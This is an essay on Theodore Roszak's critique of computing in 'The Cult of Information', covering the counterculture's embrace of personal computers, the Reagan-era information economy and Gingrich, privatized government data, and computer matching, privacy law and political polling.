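# Theodore Roszak on the politics of information: data, surveillance and military computing

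## Roszak, his book and the hopes placed in the personal computer

Theodore Roszak (1933–2011) was an American historian and social critic, best known for *The Making of a Counter Culture* (1969), which brought the word "counterculture" into general use. He turned to computers in *The Cult of Information* (1986). "Cult of information" was his name for the belief that more data and more computers by themselves bring knowledge, wealth and democracy. He argued that this belief mostly served those who already had power: corporations, government agencies, political campaigns and the military. At the time, many people expected the home computer to take power away from these groups.

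Roszak came from a working-class Catholic family in Chicago. He earned a doctorate at Princeton in 1958 with a dissertation on Thomas Cromwell, edited the pacifist journal Peace News in London in the mid-1960s, and taught history at California State University, Hayward, until he retired in 1998. Eugene McCarraher, who tells this story in the magazine Commonweal (2020), traces his politics to his opposition to what Roszak called technocracy, a society run by corporate and technical experts in the name of efficiency and rational control. Roszak saw the counterculture, the youth movement of the 1960s and early 1970s, as technocracy's opponent. He distinguished technocracy from capitalism. Richardson and Kramer (2025), in *The Social Critic Who Predicted Big Tech’s Dark Turn*, quote him as writing that one could eliminate the profiteering and "the technocracy would remain in force". He also expected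 technocracy to be good at absorbing its rebels, writing that it "can let long hair grow in high places".

### Two editions and one distinction

Pantheon published Roszak's *The Cult of Information* (1986) with the subtitle "The Folklore of Computers and the True Art of Thinking". The second edition, Roszak (1994), has a more combative subtitle, which begins "A Neo-Luddite Treatise on High Tech". According to its publisher, University of California Press (1994), the revised edition covers the disruptive part computers had come to play in international finance, "edutainment" software for children and, more hopefully, libraries and citizens' access to the Internet.

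The new subtitle is misleading about Roszak. Kairos' *The Cult of Information*, a review of the 1994 edition, quotes the preface, where he disclaims "doctrinaire technophobia" and professes a "healthy respect" for what computers can do. His quarrel was with the folklore about them. When Drake asked him what he meant by "folklore" in *The Computer Trap*, an interview from about 1987, he answered that every major technology since the steam engine has had a popular image made of promises, predictions and speculation. He was content to let a computer find a telephone number or the cheapest flight from Toronto to New Orleans, but he objected when people called this thinking. He also reminded Drake that computers were merchandise and that the industry behind them wanted to sell as many as it could.

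This rests on a distinction between information and ideas, which the 1994 edition discusses in the chapter *Of Ideas and Data*. Information, as Roszak explained it to Drake, consists of facts and figures that come in separate bundles and answer specific questions. Knowledge organises such facts at a higher level, as a scientific theory organises scattered experimental results. But the mind thinks with ideas, and ideas lead people to look for information. His example was the idea that all men are created equal, which nobody reached by research. If he was right, a citizen who lacks a clear idea of justice will not get one from a database. The distinction is probably less clean than he made it, since people who already believe in equality often need figures to find out where it is missing. He could have accepted this use of information, because the idea still comes first.

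### A people's computer

*From Satori to Silicon Valley* (Roszak, 2000) is the online version of a lecture Roszak gave at San Francisco State University in April 1985, with minor changes of style and two new sections at the end. (Satori is the Zen term for enlightenment.) In it, he explained how the counterculture came to love the personal computer, a product of the big technology it distrusted. *The Cult of Information* has a chapter on the same subject, "The Computer and the Counterculture".

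Roszak found two dreams of the future in the counterculture. Those he called Reversionaries wanted to return to the village, the farm and the handicraft. They included Stephen Gaskin, who led a bus caravan from San Francisco to a 1,700-acre farm in Tennessee in 1971. Technophiles expected advanced industry to solve the problems it had created, and their hero was Buckminster Fuller, the promoter of the geodesic dome. Many people wanted both futures at once. He remembered opening the Whole Earth Catalog, a counterculture guide to tools, and finding a manifesto for family-scale organic farming on one page and Norbert Wiener's cybernetics on the next. The personal computer suited people who wanted both, because they could build it in a garage from the most advanced components in the world.

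By Roszak's account, Resource One was the earliest American attempt to take computing away from the corporations for radical purposes. It began with a group of Berkeley computer people who came together during the protests over the invasion of Cambodia in spring 1970, unhappy that government and large companies had a near monopoly of computer power. By 1971 they had acquired a retired mainframe from the Transamerica Corporation and installed it in a San Francisco warehouse. They hoped activists would use it for mailing lists, voter surveys and a general social and economic database. The project never had much success. Roszak thought one reason was that many radical hackers had already moved their hopes to smaller desktop machines, "as if information were what radical social change most requires".

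*Resource One*, Lee Felsenstein's memoir of the project, supports Roszak on one point but not on another. Some of the money came from the San Francisco business establishment, whose children had introduced the founders to their parents. Pam Hardt, one of the founders, cornered the chairman of the Bank of America and harangued him until he raised his foundation's donation. So a computer meant to break the corporate monopoly came from one corporation and was run partly with another's money. But the project was less about data for its own sake than Roszak's jibe suggests. Hardt wanted to pool the files of the "switchboards", telephone services that referred callers to help. When two oil tankers collided under the Golden Gate Bridge in January 1971, people in the same warehouse set up a telephone centre overnight with scrounged equipment. They used it to coordinate volunteers for the clean-up,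 handling information about who could come and where to send them.

Resource One became Community Memory, an open, uncensored bulletin board with free terminals in public places such as a branch library and a Berkeley record shop. Felsenstein, who had joined Resource One after others started it, helped found both Community Memory and the Homebrew Computer Club, where Stephen Wozniak of Apple was a regular. What Roszak called "electronic populism" grew out of this world in the late 1970s. Its followers expected home terminals to open the world's databases to ordinary people, hackers to break into the secrets of companies and states, and an underground of computer-literate rebels to overthrow the technocracy. Felsenstein even designed machines that people could repair with parts from garbage cans if industry collapsed. Roszak thought this "guerrilla hacker" outlook one of the zaniest things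 the movement produced, but he also insisted that there was idealism in it.

### Why the large institutions would gain first

Roszak first objects that the hackers' uprising would depend at every point on the organisations they meant to defeat, since it would use IBM's terminals, AT&T's telephone lines, the Pentagon's rockets and Westinghouse's satellites. He had seen the same dependence with geodesic domes. Most of the domes leaked, and their builders, who wanted independence from industrial society, had to ship in struts, plywood and fibreglass from a distant city.

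The hackers had also inherited from Fuller a politics with no account of power. Fuller expected inventions to bring about the kind of change that Marx expected from class conflict. A clever individual would see possibilities in the machinery that its owners had missed, and Fuller seemed to assume that the owners would then give way. Roszak saw no reason why they should, since wealthy institutions can outspend and outlast a challenger and hire the brains they need. His precedent was LSD, which the CIA had tested on human subjects as a possible means of mind control before Ken Kesey and Timothy Leary promoted it to the public. He predicted that corporations and security agencies would likewise build a new system of surveillance and control long before the personal computer could do anything for democracy.

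This prediction of who would come first was almost certain to be right, because governments and large firms had been running computers for decades before anyone could buy one for the home. It is harder to say whether a head start lasts, and the example of LSD does not settle the question. The CIA had the drug early but did not decide what Kesey's audiences would do with it. The points about money, patience and hired talent are stronger, since those advantages last even after the technology becomes cheap.

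Roszak thought sincere people believed otherwise partly because of drugs. Rock music needed amplifiers, light shows needed projectors, and LSD came out of the laboratories of the Swiss firm Sandoz. He suspected that young people who thought they had found enlightenment through industrial products were ready to expect political liberation from another, the computer, and the euphoria made the grimmest political realities look like "paper tigers". He quoted Stewart Brand, the editor of the Whole Earth Catalog, who said that his generation "swallowed computers whole, just like dope".

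The enthusiasm was useful to the industry, whatever its origin. The name "Apple" gave a hard-edged technology a soft, organic image, and Fuller's disciples did much to shape the style and expectations of Silicon Valley. Once the dream of going back to the land had faded, the rebels were left with the same love of technology as the mainstream, and they unintentionally ended up on the side of the companies.

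The support for the chemical part of this argument is thin, consisting mainly of a parallel and a quip. Felsenstein describes a community around a pacifist bookshop in Menlo Park, with a free university in a nearby storefront and a project to teach children programming. He says the community had a technical base, whereas the San Francisco beats had a literary one. Knowing how to build and use computers gave such people a simpler reason to trust the machines.

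John McCarthy, the Stanford pioneer of artificial intelligence, had taken part in the same free university. His unfinished notes for a review of Roszak's book survive as SAILDART's *Review of his The Cult of Information* (1986). Though McCarthy agreed that there was much exaggeration about personal computers, he could find no cult, since there was no central organisation or leader but "merely a bunch of fads" and the usual advertising. He added that the hucksters were running around in circles like everyone else. This is a fair criticism of the book's title, but it does less to weaken Roszak's argument about power, because a company can profit from an enthusiasm that it neither planned nor understood.

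### Winner's test of the same belief

A year before Roszak's lecture, Langdon Winner (1984) had reached much the same conclusion in *Mythinformation in the high-tech era*. Winner, then at the University of California at Santa Cruz, defined "mythinformation" as the almost religious conviction that computers and wide access to electronic information will automatically make a better world. He argued that the enthusiasts' politics rested on four assumptions: people are short of information, information is knowledge, knowledge is power, and wider access to information therefore strengthens democracy and equalises power.

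He rejected all four. He pointed out that the US Army was turning away recruits who could not read its manuals. These young people had plenty of information about the world but lacked the education to turn it into skills, and a data network would not give them that education. Knowledge brings power only in particular circumstances. A citrus farmer who knows that frost is coming can protect the crop, but someone may fully understand a political problem and be unable to do anything about it. Winner held that democracy rests on the people's claim to rule and their willingness to act together. Americans had let television replace face-to-face politics, and fewer of them voted.

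In his best-known comparison, Winner wrote that someone with a personal computer was no more a match for the National Security Agency than someone with a hang glider was for the US Air Force. He allowed that cheap computers might let everybody do more, but in a conflict it matters what the other side has. The Paris Commune of 1871 had armed its people and lost to a better-equipped army. Winner cited *Computers and Politics* (1982), in which James Danziger and colleagues described studies that usually showed powerful groups adapting computers to keep control. He guessed that any computer revolution would be conservative.

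Roszak and Winner disagreed about whether this outcome was inevitable. In 1985 Roszak suspected an "insurmountable hostility" between large-scale technology and the communal values the counterculture wished to save. Winner thought a computerised society could be democratic and equal if people deliberately designed its institutions and limited concentrations of power. He criticised the enthusiasts for expecting democracy and equality as a by-product of computing. Winner's position is easier to defend, and Roszak seems to have moved towards it. In the 1994 edition, according to the University of California Press, he finds ways in which libraries and free access to the Internet could make the computer "a democratic and liberating force".

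### What cheap machines did give people

The best case for the small computer rests on comparing what a person could do with one to what that person could do before, not to what the National Security Agency could do. A person with a computer and a telephone line could publish to strangers without owning a press or persuading an editor, and could find others who cared about the same thing. Dave Hughes, a former infantry commander who became an online activist, told Howard Rheingold, in *Electronic Frontiers and Online Activists*, that Tom Paine would have published *Common Sense* on a computer bulletin board. Paine could help defeat the British army without outgunning it himself, because some of his readers fought it.

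This case also answers Winner by his own standard. If democracy depends on people acting together, then tools for finding one another matter more to it than databases do, and Community Memory was such a tool. Winner feared that people would log on, receive the latest information, send back an instant response and stop meeting in person. But his evidence was television, which does not let viewers answer back or start a topic, as a bulletin board does. His analogy cannot settle the empirical question of whether people who talk online then go out and do something together.

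The larger difficulty is who owns the networks. In *The Virtual Community*, Rheingold thought online groups might revitalise democracy or prove an "attractively packaged substitute" for it. He warned that the amateur bulletin boards and non-profit networks existed alongside Prodigy, a commercial service on which IBM and Sears had reportedly spent $1 billion.

### Afterthoughts, 2000 and 2025

Roszak argued in his 1985 lecture that the counterculture's romance with technology had won out over its longing for the land. The man who had commissioned the lecture summarized it this way in the Whole Earth Review's *Review of Theodore Roszak’s From Satori to Silicon Valley*. In the sections he added in 2000, Roszak concluded instead that neither side had won and that the "corporados", who saw the computer simply as a commodity to sell, had "picked up all the marbles".

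Roszak illustrated the result with William Gibson's science fiction, in which multinational companies own the cities and outlaws can only sabotage them. Orwell and Zamyatin had assumed that only a central state was strong enough to rule the world. Roszak now took seriously the possibility that profit-seeking companies would rule it, with no interest in keeping order or cleaning up after themselves. This fits poorly with his 1969 view that technocracy would survive the end of profiteering, because by 2000 he saw profit as the main force.

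Roszak scorned what "access to information" had come to mean, which as far as he could see was another way to order a pizza or look up baseball scores. But he also read the angry messages that young people were posting in online cyberpunk discussion groups, and found in them the protest he had been looking for. He took them as a sign of life, though an immature one that needed the help of older people who knew some history.

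Richardson and Kramer published their essay in The Nation on 31 January 2025, eleven days after Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos, Sundar Pichai and Elon Musk attended Donald Trump's inauguration. They thought the scene vindicated Roszak. They also compared the investor Marc Andreessen's belief that more technology can solve any material problem with Roszak's earlier description of the Technophiles, who believed that industry "generates its own best medicine". The two beliefs are closely alike. Richardson and Kramer dated Roszak's phrase "an attractive hope" to 1986, but it comes from his 1985 lecture. They also had him say that corporations were already using technology to bring in a new era of surveillance. That passage, from the same lecture, is a forecast and covers security agencies as well as corporations.

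The inauguration fits what Roszak said about the concentration of power better than what he said about who would hold it. The giants in his lecture are IBM, AT&T and Westinghouse, and he expected moneyed elites of that kind to outlast the garage inventors. Facebook, Amazon and Google did not exist in 1985, and Apple came out of the movement he was describing. Some of the outsiders beat the incumbents and then became large institutions themselves. This outcome is closer to his 1969 remark about long hair in high places than to his 1985 picture of old money waiting for its challengers to give up.

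## The information economy of the Reagan years

Several popular writers in the early 1980s expected computers to make the whole country richer. They believed that producing and trading information was replacing manufacturing as the source of wealth, creating an "information economy". Roszak answered them in "The Data Merchants", a chapter of *The Cult of Information*. He thought their forecast was largely a sales pitch, and wanted to explain why conservative politicians had adopted it.

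### The forecast and its politician

In *The Third Wave* (1980), the journalist Alvin Toffler divided history into waves. Farming was the first, industry the second, and the third was a civilisation built on computers and telecommunications. He predicted that factories would make goods in small runs, broadcasters would lose their audiences to specialised channels, and many people would work from home in an "electronic cottage". The sociologist Daniel Bell, in *The Cultural Contradictions of Newt Gingrich*, quotes Toffler's prediction that the new civilisation "will topple bureaucracies, reduce the role of the nation state". John Naisbitt's bestseller *Megatrends* (1982) reduced the future to ten trends, the first of which was the move from an industrial society to an information society.

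Newt Gingrich, a young Republican congressman from suburban Atlanta, made a political programme out of this. A journalist who met him at the World Science Fiction Convention in 1983 recalls in Reason's *Future Tense* that no other member of Congress thought the event worth addressing. Gingrich was then calling for huge public works in space and a national information network like Minitel, the French system of home terminals. He published *Window of Opportunity* in 1984. According to The New York Review of Books, his influences included Toffler and Toffler's wife and co-author, Heidi, whom he counted as "dear friends".

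Gingrich set out the programme more fully in *To Renew America* (1995), which *Newt's Clean Slate, or American Exceptionalism in the Information Age* (Guthey, 1997) examines at length. He listed free enterprise and the spirit of invention among the five principles of American civilisation, and complained that taxes, regulation and lawsuits had smothered free enterprise. He expected much of life to move into the home, where a "diagnostic chair" would take a patient's blood pressure and analyse a blood sample. He also expected software to draw up wills and adoption papers, and lawyers to find other work.

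By then Gingrich was Speaker of the House. The Los Angeles Times' *What Gingrich Skipped in His Guru's Bible* (1995) reports that he startled the Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, by telling its members to judge each proposal by whether it would help America into the "Third Wave information society". He also suggested a tax break to help the poorest Americans buy laptops. These events followed Roszak's second edition and show that the doctrine gained influence after he attacked it.

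Gingrich adopted only some of Toffler's ideas. As the Los Angeles Times article points out, Toffler also wanted worldwide codes of conduct for corporations, global stockpiles of food and voting rules that gave minorities more power. The New Republic warned against identifying the Tofflers' philosophy with that of conservative Republicans, and noted that the couple had begun as Marxists. Gingrich kept the parts that suited technology companies and dropped the parts that would have restrained them. This only weakly supports Roszak's suspicion, because a person can accept a forecast and still reject the forecaster's remedies.

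### Why conservatives took up high technology

Conservatives had no obvious reason to welcome the Third Wave, which Toffler wrote was hurling about "the lifeboats of family, church and state". Roszak called the conservatives who welcomed it anyway "opportunists". The name seems to play on the "opportunity society", which Bell notes Gingrich and the Republicans offered in place of the welfare state.

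Roszak's explanation was partly geographical. He linked the computer industry to defence spending and to the Sunbelt, the southern and western states to which people and factories had been moving for decades. This would explain how a politician could advocate free enterprise and still favour an industry that depended partly on federal money, since the money came through military contracts rather than welfare. Such a politician could also promise growth through high technology without rescuing the older, unionised industries of the North. Gingrich's district fits this description, but a single congressman is weak evidence of a general pattern.

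A writer in Reason, a libertarian magazine that agreed with Roszak on very little, also saw that this kind of free enterprise needed a good deal of planning. She liked Gingrich's enthusiasm but thought he "can't really let go of central control", citing the space projects, the national network and the laptop credits. She compared his approach to engineers designing widgets and called it a technocratic trap.

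Bell also found it ironic that an economy based on computers and telecommunications would strengthen the educated elite that Gingrich had built a career on attacking, since these technologies depend on theoretical knowledge from the major research universities. Roszak had meant something close to this by "technocracy" since 1969.

### How sales talk became doctrine

Computer companies stood to profit from telling people that the future belonged to those with computers. In its review of Roszak, the Wilson Quarterly's *Current Books* (1986) lists the promoters of the information industry as computer companies, artificial intelligence specialists and futurologists of the Toffler and Naisbitt school. They promised a brighter economy, better schools and houses that could "talk". Once futurists had presented this sales pitch as historically inevitable, politicians could treat buying computers as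 a national duty.

Education is the clearest case. American universities were short of money, yet according to the same review they spent $1.3 billion in 1984 on making students "computer literate". Roszak argued that such literacy would not last, since each generation of machines was easier to use than the last. This was a good argument against lessons in operating a particular machine, but a weaker one against programming, which teaches methods that outlast the hardware. He also cited evidence that most educational software had little real value, according to Publishers Weekly's *Cult of Information* (1986).

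Many people who repeated the sales talk had nothing to sell. John McCarthy copied several examples into his review notes at SAILDART. Richard Cyert, the president of Carnegie-Mellon University, said the great university of the future would be the one with a great computer system. McCarthy commented "Maybe so", but not with the facilities Cyert had described. Paul Kalaghan, a dean of computer science at Northeastern University, compared computer literacy to "carrying a six-gun on the old frontier".

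Roszak thought the enthusiasm did economic harm. The Wilson Quarterly reports his argument that faith in a high-tech service economy made suburban Americans indifferent to the fate of older industries, and even of farming. The futurists had a reasonable answer. Farming had already shed most of its workers without producing less food, and manufacturing might do the same, so a shift of jobs into information work need not mean that the country had neglected its factories. But this answer addresses only factory output, and offers little to a steelworker in his fifties who was unlikely to find work in the new economy.

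### The machine in the living room

The industry also needed households to buy computers, so it promoted the home "information center", from which a family would consult the world's databases. Roszak considered this a chimera, according to Publishers Weekly. In Steinberg's account of his case (*Sammelrezension*, 1987, in German), clever sales managers had talked middle-class American households into buying microcomputers, which then mostly lay unused because the owners could find nothing sensible to do with them. He also objected that network connections were expensive and that the networks carried some ugly things, including white supremacist material and the names and addresses of children for sexual exploitation.

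The argument about cost was the strongest of these in 1986. A family that wanted the weather forecast or a recipe already had a newspaper and a shelf of books, so a database had to be much better to justify paying for a computer, a modem and the connection.

The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews (1986) thought Roszak underestimated the public. The reviewer pointed out that Roszak had written the book on a word processor without mistaking it for more than a tool for routine work, and saw no reason for his fear that other people would make that mistake. The idle computers are evidence for both sides, because their owners did recognize the machines' limits, but only after buying them.

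### Public information for sale

If information was becoming a source of wealth, somebody had to own it, and much of the most valuable information in the United States belonged to the public. Schiller and Schiller (1982) described how this public information was being privatized in *The Privatizing of Information*, published in The Nation fifteen months after Ronald Reagan took office. Anita Schiller was a reference librarian at the University of California at San Diego, and Herbert Schiller wrote on the information business.

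Taxpayers had paid for the census, for example, but the Census Bureau cancelled its plans to publish reports by ZIP code, a postal area small enough for the figures to describe a neighbourhood. A group of large companies then formed a consortium to buy the Bureau's computer tapes and compile the figures for its own members. A retail chain in the consortium could study a neighbourhood before opening a shop there, while a tenants' association in the same streets got no report, even though it had helped to pay for the count. The figures were not secret, but in 1982 a tape was useful only to someone with a large computer and a programmer.

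Government publishing was shrinking. In April 1981 Reagan and his Office of Management and Budget ordered a moratorium on new periodicals, pamphlets and audio-visual products. By November, according to reports that the Schillers cite, agencies had cancelled more than 900 items, many of them about food, health, energy and social welfare. In January 1982 the head of the Government Printing Office said he wanted to close 24 of its 27 bookstores because they lost money and competed with private business. The same month the office ended its free monthly list of selected publications and suggested that readers who wanted more subscribe to the full catalogue, at $90 a year.

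The Schillers blamed much of this on the Information Industry Association, a lobby founded in 1968 with more than 150 members, among them IBM and Time Inc. Its directors included people from Dow Jones, Xerox and the arms maker Lockheed. The association held that government should do nothing that private firms could do, and it wanted them to take over the work of the National Technical Information Service, a federal publisher that already had to cover its costs from sales. It also helped force the National Institute of Mental Health to phase out a cheap public database, though the institute also faced budget cuts.

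Some of this predated Reagan. The technical service was set up in 1964, and Congress had created, or at least tolerated, its self-financing approach long before he took office. The law that gave the Office of Management and Budget discretion over government publications dated from December 1980, the month before his inauguration. Some of the cuts would probably have come without any lobbying, because the administration wanted to spend less on almost everything except defence. Still, the Schillers show that a company could profit from the information economy without producing any new information, by getting the government to stop giving information away, which Roszak's critics tended to overlook.

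### Roszak's library

Roszak wrote that if computerised information services have a natural place anywhere in society, it is in the public library. Steinberg, who reports this, explains that library computers can lead readers to books, which give them something to think about as well as information. In the preface to the 1994 edition, which Kairos quotes, Roszak called the computer "a valuable public servant".

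The proposal addresses several of his complaints. A town can share the cost of a terminal that few families could justify buying, and librarians have no machines to sell. The proposal could also build on the more than 1,300 depository libraries that already received federal publications for public use. The Information Industry Association wanted these libraries to receive cash instead, which they would spend on information packages from private firms. Schiller and Schiller feared that this would leave the collections incomplete, but the association had not succeeded by April 1982.

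According to Steinberg, American industry had given countless computers to schools but none to libraries. He suspected the aim was to strengthen children's faith in information. A simpler, commercial explanation is that schoolchildren grow up to be customers, while a single library terminal might save many people nearby from buying their own.

According to McCarthy's notes at SAILDART, Roszak himself pointed out that people did not make full use of the libraries they already had. If so, putting a terminal in an underused library will not do much for democracy. Roszak's proposal is better as a plan for fairness, since it would let people who want the information get it without being rich.

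### Plot or fads

McCarthy's outline for the review contains the question "deep plot or natural overenthusiasm", and he answered that there were only some fads. An earlier draft at SAILDART shows that he was commissioned to write 1,000 to 1,200 words for $150 by the middle of May 1986. The fullest draft is dated 20 May and still has a reminder to himself, in capitals, to reread. No published version seems to exist, and he was still making up his mind when he wrote these remarks.

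Roszak's argument does not depend on a conspiracy. A computer company wanted sales, a futurist wanted readers, and a congressman wanted a programme for growth without raising taxes. Each could repeat the same forecast, and even believe it, without consulting the others. They were rather badly coordinated. Washington Technology's *Newt's Turn to Ride the Highway* (1995) quotes a spokesman for the Electronic Industries Association who was "highly supportive" of Gingrich's vision, while the director of the Software Publishers Association told the same paper that what Gingrich wanted to do was "anybody's guess".

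The choice between a plot and overenthusiasm also leaves out ordinary lobbying. The Information Industry Association had an office in Washington and stated its aims openly, and some of them became policy. Guthey finds that since the telegraph, reformers had greeted each new means of communication as a force that would end unjust power, and companies had promoted their products in similar language. In his account, the two kinds of rhetoric merged around 1970, during arguments over broadcasting, when business established the idea that only deregulation and free markets could empower the individual. If he is right, Gingrich inherited a doctrine older than the home computer, and Roszak put too much weight on the Sunbelt.

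Shared interests explain why so many people repeated the forecast, but they don't show whether it was correct, since a correct forecast could also profit IBM.

### How the forecasts turned out

The futurists were right about the direction of employment. Manufacturing employs a smaller share of Americans than it did in 1986, and working from home has become ordinary. They were less reliable about the security of information work. Bell pointed out that white-collar workers made up more than 45 per cent of the unemployed in the recession of 1991–1993, double the number in the recession ten years earlier, and that IBM itself was in trouble. Gingrich expected honeymoons in space to be in vogue by 2020, and he promised that an America that embraced science and innovation would grow at a "fantastic pace". Neither prediction came true. Since 2000 the American economy has on average grown more slowly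 than it did in the industrial decades after the Second World War.

Roszak forecast a two-tier society, according to the blurb of a later paperback from James Clarke & Co. "Data merchants" would control most industries through their hold on marketing data, while those at the bottom would lose their jobs to machines or to other countries. The publisher calls his predictions "eerily accurate", but it has an interest in promoting the book. Roszak and the futurists hardly differed on the loss of factory jobs, but they disagreed about whether the people who lost them would find anything as good. Bell's figures are a reason to side with Roszak, at least for the early 1990s.

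His dismissal of the home information centre has aged much worse. Cheap connections and the World Wide Web removed the objection about cost, and people now use computers at home to bank, shop and read government documents. McCarthy complained in 1986 that the services on offer would not even bring the texts of world literature into the home, but many of those texts are now available there for free.

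## Files, polls and the flood of facts

Companies sold the home information centre as a way for families to look things up, but Roszak worried more about institutions using computers to look up information on families. Two chapters of *The Cult of Information*, "The Politics of Information" and "In the Wrong Hands", deal with the political uses of data, and the second includes parts called "The Surveillance Machine" and "The Polling Machine". He thought officials and companies could watch people through their files, campaigns could manage them through polls, and a government could mislead them by issuing enough true facts.

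### Files and the machines that compare them

In December 1985, a few months before Roszak's book came out, a Boston Globe article by Ross Gelbspan described the files that federal agencies already held (reprinted in Computers and People, 1986). Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had counted 85 computerised record systems for law enforcement, investigation or intelligence. They held 288 million records on 114 million people, about half the population, and the count left out the CIA and the National Security Agency. Police consulted the FBI's National Crime Information Center nearly 400,000 times a day, sometimes to check people who had only committed a traffic violation. An FBI audit found at least 12,000 invalid or inaccurate records in each day's responses, or about 3 per cent.

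Companies kept files too. U.D. Registry, a Californian firm, sold landlords information about tenants, who often did not know the file existed and had no legal right to correct it. Gandy (1989) argued in *The Surveillance Society* that the information industries grew mainly because of the expanding surveillance needs of multinational companies, rather than changes in consumer demand.

The same issue of Computers and People reprinted a short satire from 1969, in which the programmer Dennie Van Tassel imagined a "National Data Bank" report on one day of his life in 1987. He buys petrol, bourbon and some expensive lingerie, and makes a few telephone calls. The computer finds that the lingerie is not his wife's size and that two and a half hours are unaccounted for. It also guesses from three purchases that he probably has a weakness for young blondes, and prints the guess as analysis. A shop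 assistant knew about the lingerie and a travel agent knew about Las Vegas, but only the data bank could combine the two facts.

No such data bank existed in 1985. According to Gelbspan, the Carter administration had withdrawn a proposal for a national database after critics invoked Big Brother. Computer matching gave agencies some of the same power without one. An agency takes a list of people, usually with their Social Security numbers, and compares it with a list that another agency or a company compiled for a different reason. The computer picks out everyone who appears on both lists or whose entries conflict. For example, a bank reports a customer's interest so that the tax authorities can check a tax return, and matching lets an agency use the same report to check a claim for benefits.

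### One match in numbers

In *Computer Matching to Detect Error, Waste, and Fraud in Government Programs*, Campbell (1982) defended computer matching before a Senate subcommittee on behalf of the General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending for Congress. His best example concerned Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for poor people who are old, blind or disabled. In 1978 the Social Security Administration gave the Internal Revenue Service the numbers of 5,000 recipients who said they had no income from bank accounts. The tax service found that 13.5 per cent of them did have such income. From the amounts, Social Security estimated that 2.5 per cent of the 5,000 owned more than the programme allowed.

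The match picked out 675 people, of whom about 125 were over the limit and the other 550 or so were not. Many of those 550 had presumably failed to mention a small account, so they were not all false matches in the strict sense. But a mistyped number would produce the same result, and an account held for a relative might too. The tax service released only totals, so the test could not distinguish a concealed account from a clerical error.

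Social Security projected that more than 100,000 recipients may have been overpaid a total of $122 million a year, or about $1,200 each, because of unreported assets. At the rates in the test, a full match would have flagged about 540,000 people to find those 100,000. Someone then has to check the flagged cases, usually by hand, and Campbell admitted that the cost of checking was the hardest to estimate. He also warned that bad data made matches more expensive and caused agencies to miss improper payments.

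He asked Congress to open the tax files for this purpose, and Congress largely did so in 1984. According to *The Income and Eligibility Verification System (IEVS)*, from the HHS Office of Inspector General, the federal government has required every state since the mid-1980s to run a matching system for family welfare, food stamps and Medicaid. Gelbspan reported that by the end of 1985 the Reagan administration also wanted to send tax records on unearned income to the agencies that ran veterans' benefits, student loans and housing aid.

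Massachusetts had already shown what could go wrong after a computer match. In 1979 the state used a match that the Social Security Administration had prepared to begin a fraud investigation of welfare recipients. Judge Garrity granted a temporary restraining order against the investigation that April, as he recorded in *15,844 Welfare Recipients v. King* (1979). According to the facts set out in the case, officials then did a "desk review", which left about 6,000 people. If the review started with all 15,844, it removed about three in five. The department also promised to remove from its case files whatever it had learned by contacting clients about the match. But the district court refused the recipients a preliminary injunction, as Chief Judge Coffin noted on appeal.

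Defenders of matching still had a good case, because money paid to people who weren't entitled to it couldn't go to those who were. Campbell reported that a 1976 comparison of Supplemental Security Income with veterans' and railway pensions had found more than $60 million a year in erroneous payments, and that similar matches were now saving over $100 million a year. The GAO had spent about $100,000 developing its matching software and identified $2 million in overpayments in a single project, but it had collected only about $500,000 of that.

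The GAO itself became more doubtful. In its 1987 statement *Computer Matching*, it acknowledged that there was no established method for weighing the costs of a match against its benefits, and that federal agencies mostly decided informally. Privacy is especially hard to include in such a calculation. Each of the 550 people in the 1978 test would have had to explain a bank account to an official, and nobody had assigned a monetary value to that.

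### What the privacy laws changed

The Privacy Act of 1974 already required federal agencies to publish notices of their record systems and let people see and correct their own files. It also restricted disclosure, but allowed an agency to share records for a "routine use" compatible with the purpose for which it had collected them. Agencies interpreted this exception broadly enough to permit matching. The Tax Reform Act of 1976 protected tax records more strictly, so Campbell needed Congress to amend that law.

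One of Gelbspan's sources, the law professor George Trubow, predicted that Congress would respond only to a clearly identified abuse, by which time it would be too late. He was too pessimistic about what it would take for Congress to act. In 1988 it passed the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act, sponsored by Senator William Cohen, whose aide had complained to Gelbspan that linked files amounted to the national databank of the 1970s. Ortiz (2022) explains in *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* that Congress wanted more administrative control and oversight of matching. The act required agencies to sign written agreements and get approval from an internal board. Before cutting someone's benefits, they also had to verify the match and give that person a chance to contest the match.

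These rules dealt with the Massachusetts problem by treating a match as a lead rather than proof. They did much less to limit the number of matches. GAO's *Computer Matching* (1993) found that the Act had little effect on the quality of agencies' decisions. Agencies had justified their programmes with billions of dollars in projected savings but often lacked the data to support them.

The Act also did not cover everything. In 2014 and 2015 Massachusetts checked households on food stamps against the state's own wage and hiring data, sent out hundreds of thousands of notices, and closed thousands of cases. Mass Legal Services' *Big Settlement in Wage Match Lawsuit* reports that the state stopped using the match to decide current eligibility in March 2015 and later settled, sending notices to about 28,000 households. Because the data came from the state's revenue department, the federal Act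 probably gave these households little protection.

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14243, "Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos". The justification for sharing records had hardly changed since Campbell's testimony. The order directed the heads of agencies to give designated officials full and prompt access to unclassified records, and to let agencies share and consolidate them. It also sought data from federally funded state programmes, including data in outside companies' databases. The order applied only as far as existing law permitted, so it did not repeal the Acts of 1974 and 1988. But it reversed their presumption that an agency should keep its records to itself unless it had a particular reason to share them.

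This seems to support Roszak's 1985 forecast that official and corporate surveillance would come before electronic democracy. Jerry Berman of the American Civil Liberties Union made the point about government more precisely that year when he told Gelbspan that it could link its record systems "whenever it wants", and the president who issued the order wanted them linked.

Roszak did not foresee how companies would come to collect personal data. He expected the computer industry to make its money by selling computers, but Google and Facebook gave their services away and sold advertising based on what they learned about their users. People type their worries into these services every day, and this voluntary supply of data has made commercial files far more detailed than those of the landlords' registries and credit bureaus of the 1980s.

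### The pollster's numbers

Surveillance files concern particular people, but a pollster can learn what will move people without using their names. Roszak's example was Richard Wirthlin, who worked for Ronald Reagan. Roszak's account of him is available in an extract, *Incremental Certainty* (2016). It goes back to the first edition, because in 1987 Steinberg quoted its remark about Wirthlin making Reagan president.

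Early in the 1980 campaign Reagan spoke so sternly about the Soviet Union that his opponent could portray him as a warmonger. He then began to use the word "peace" more often and to describe his position on armaments as "a margin of safety". Roszak attributed the change to Wirthlin, a former economist at Brigham Young University who had founded a market research firm, Decision Making Information, in the late 1960s. Unlike other advisers, who had hunches, Wirthlin had figures, which in Roszak's words "looked like science".

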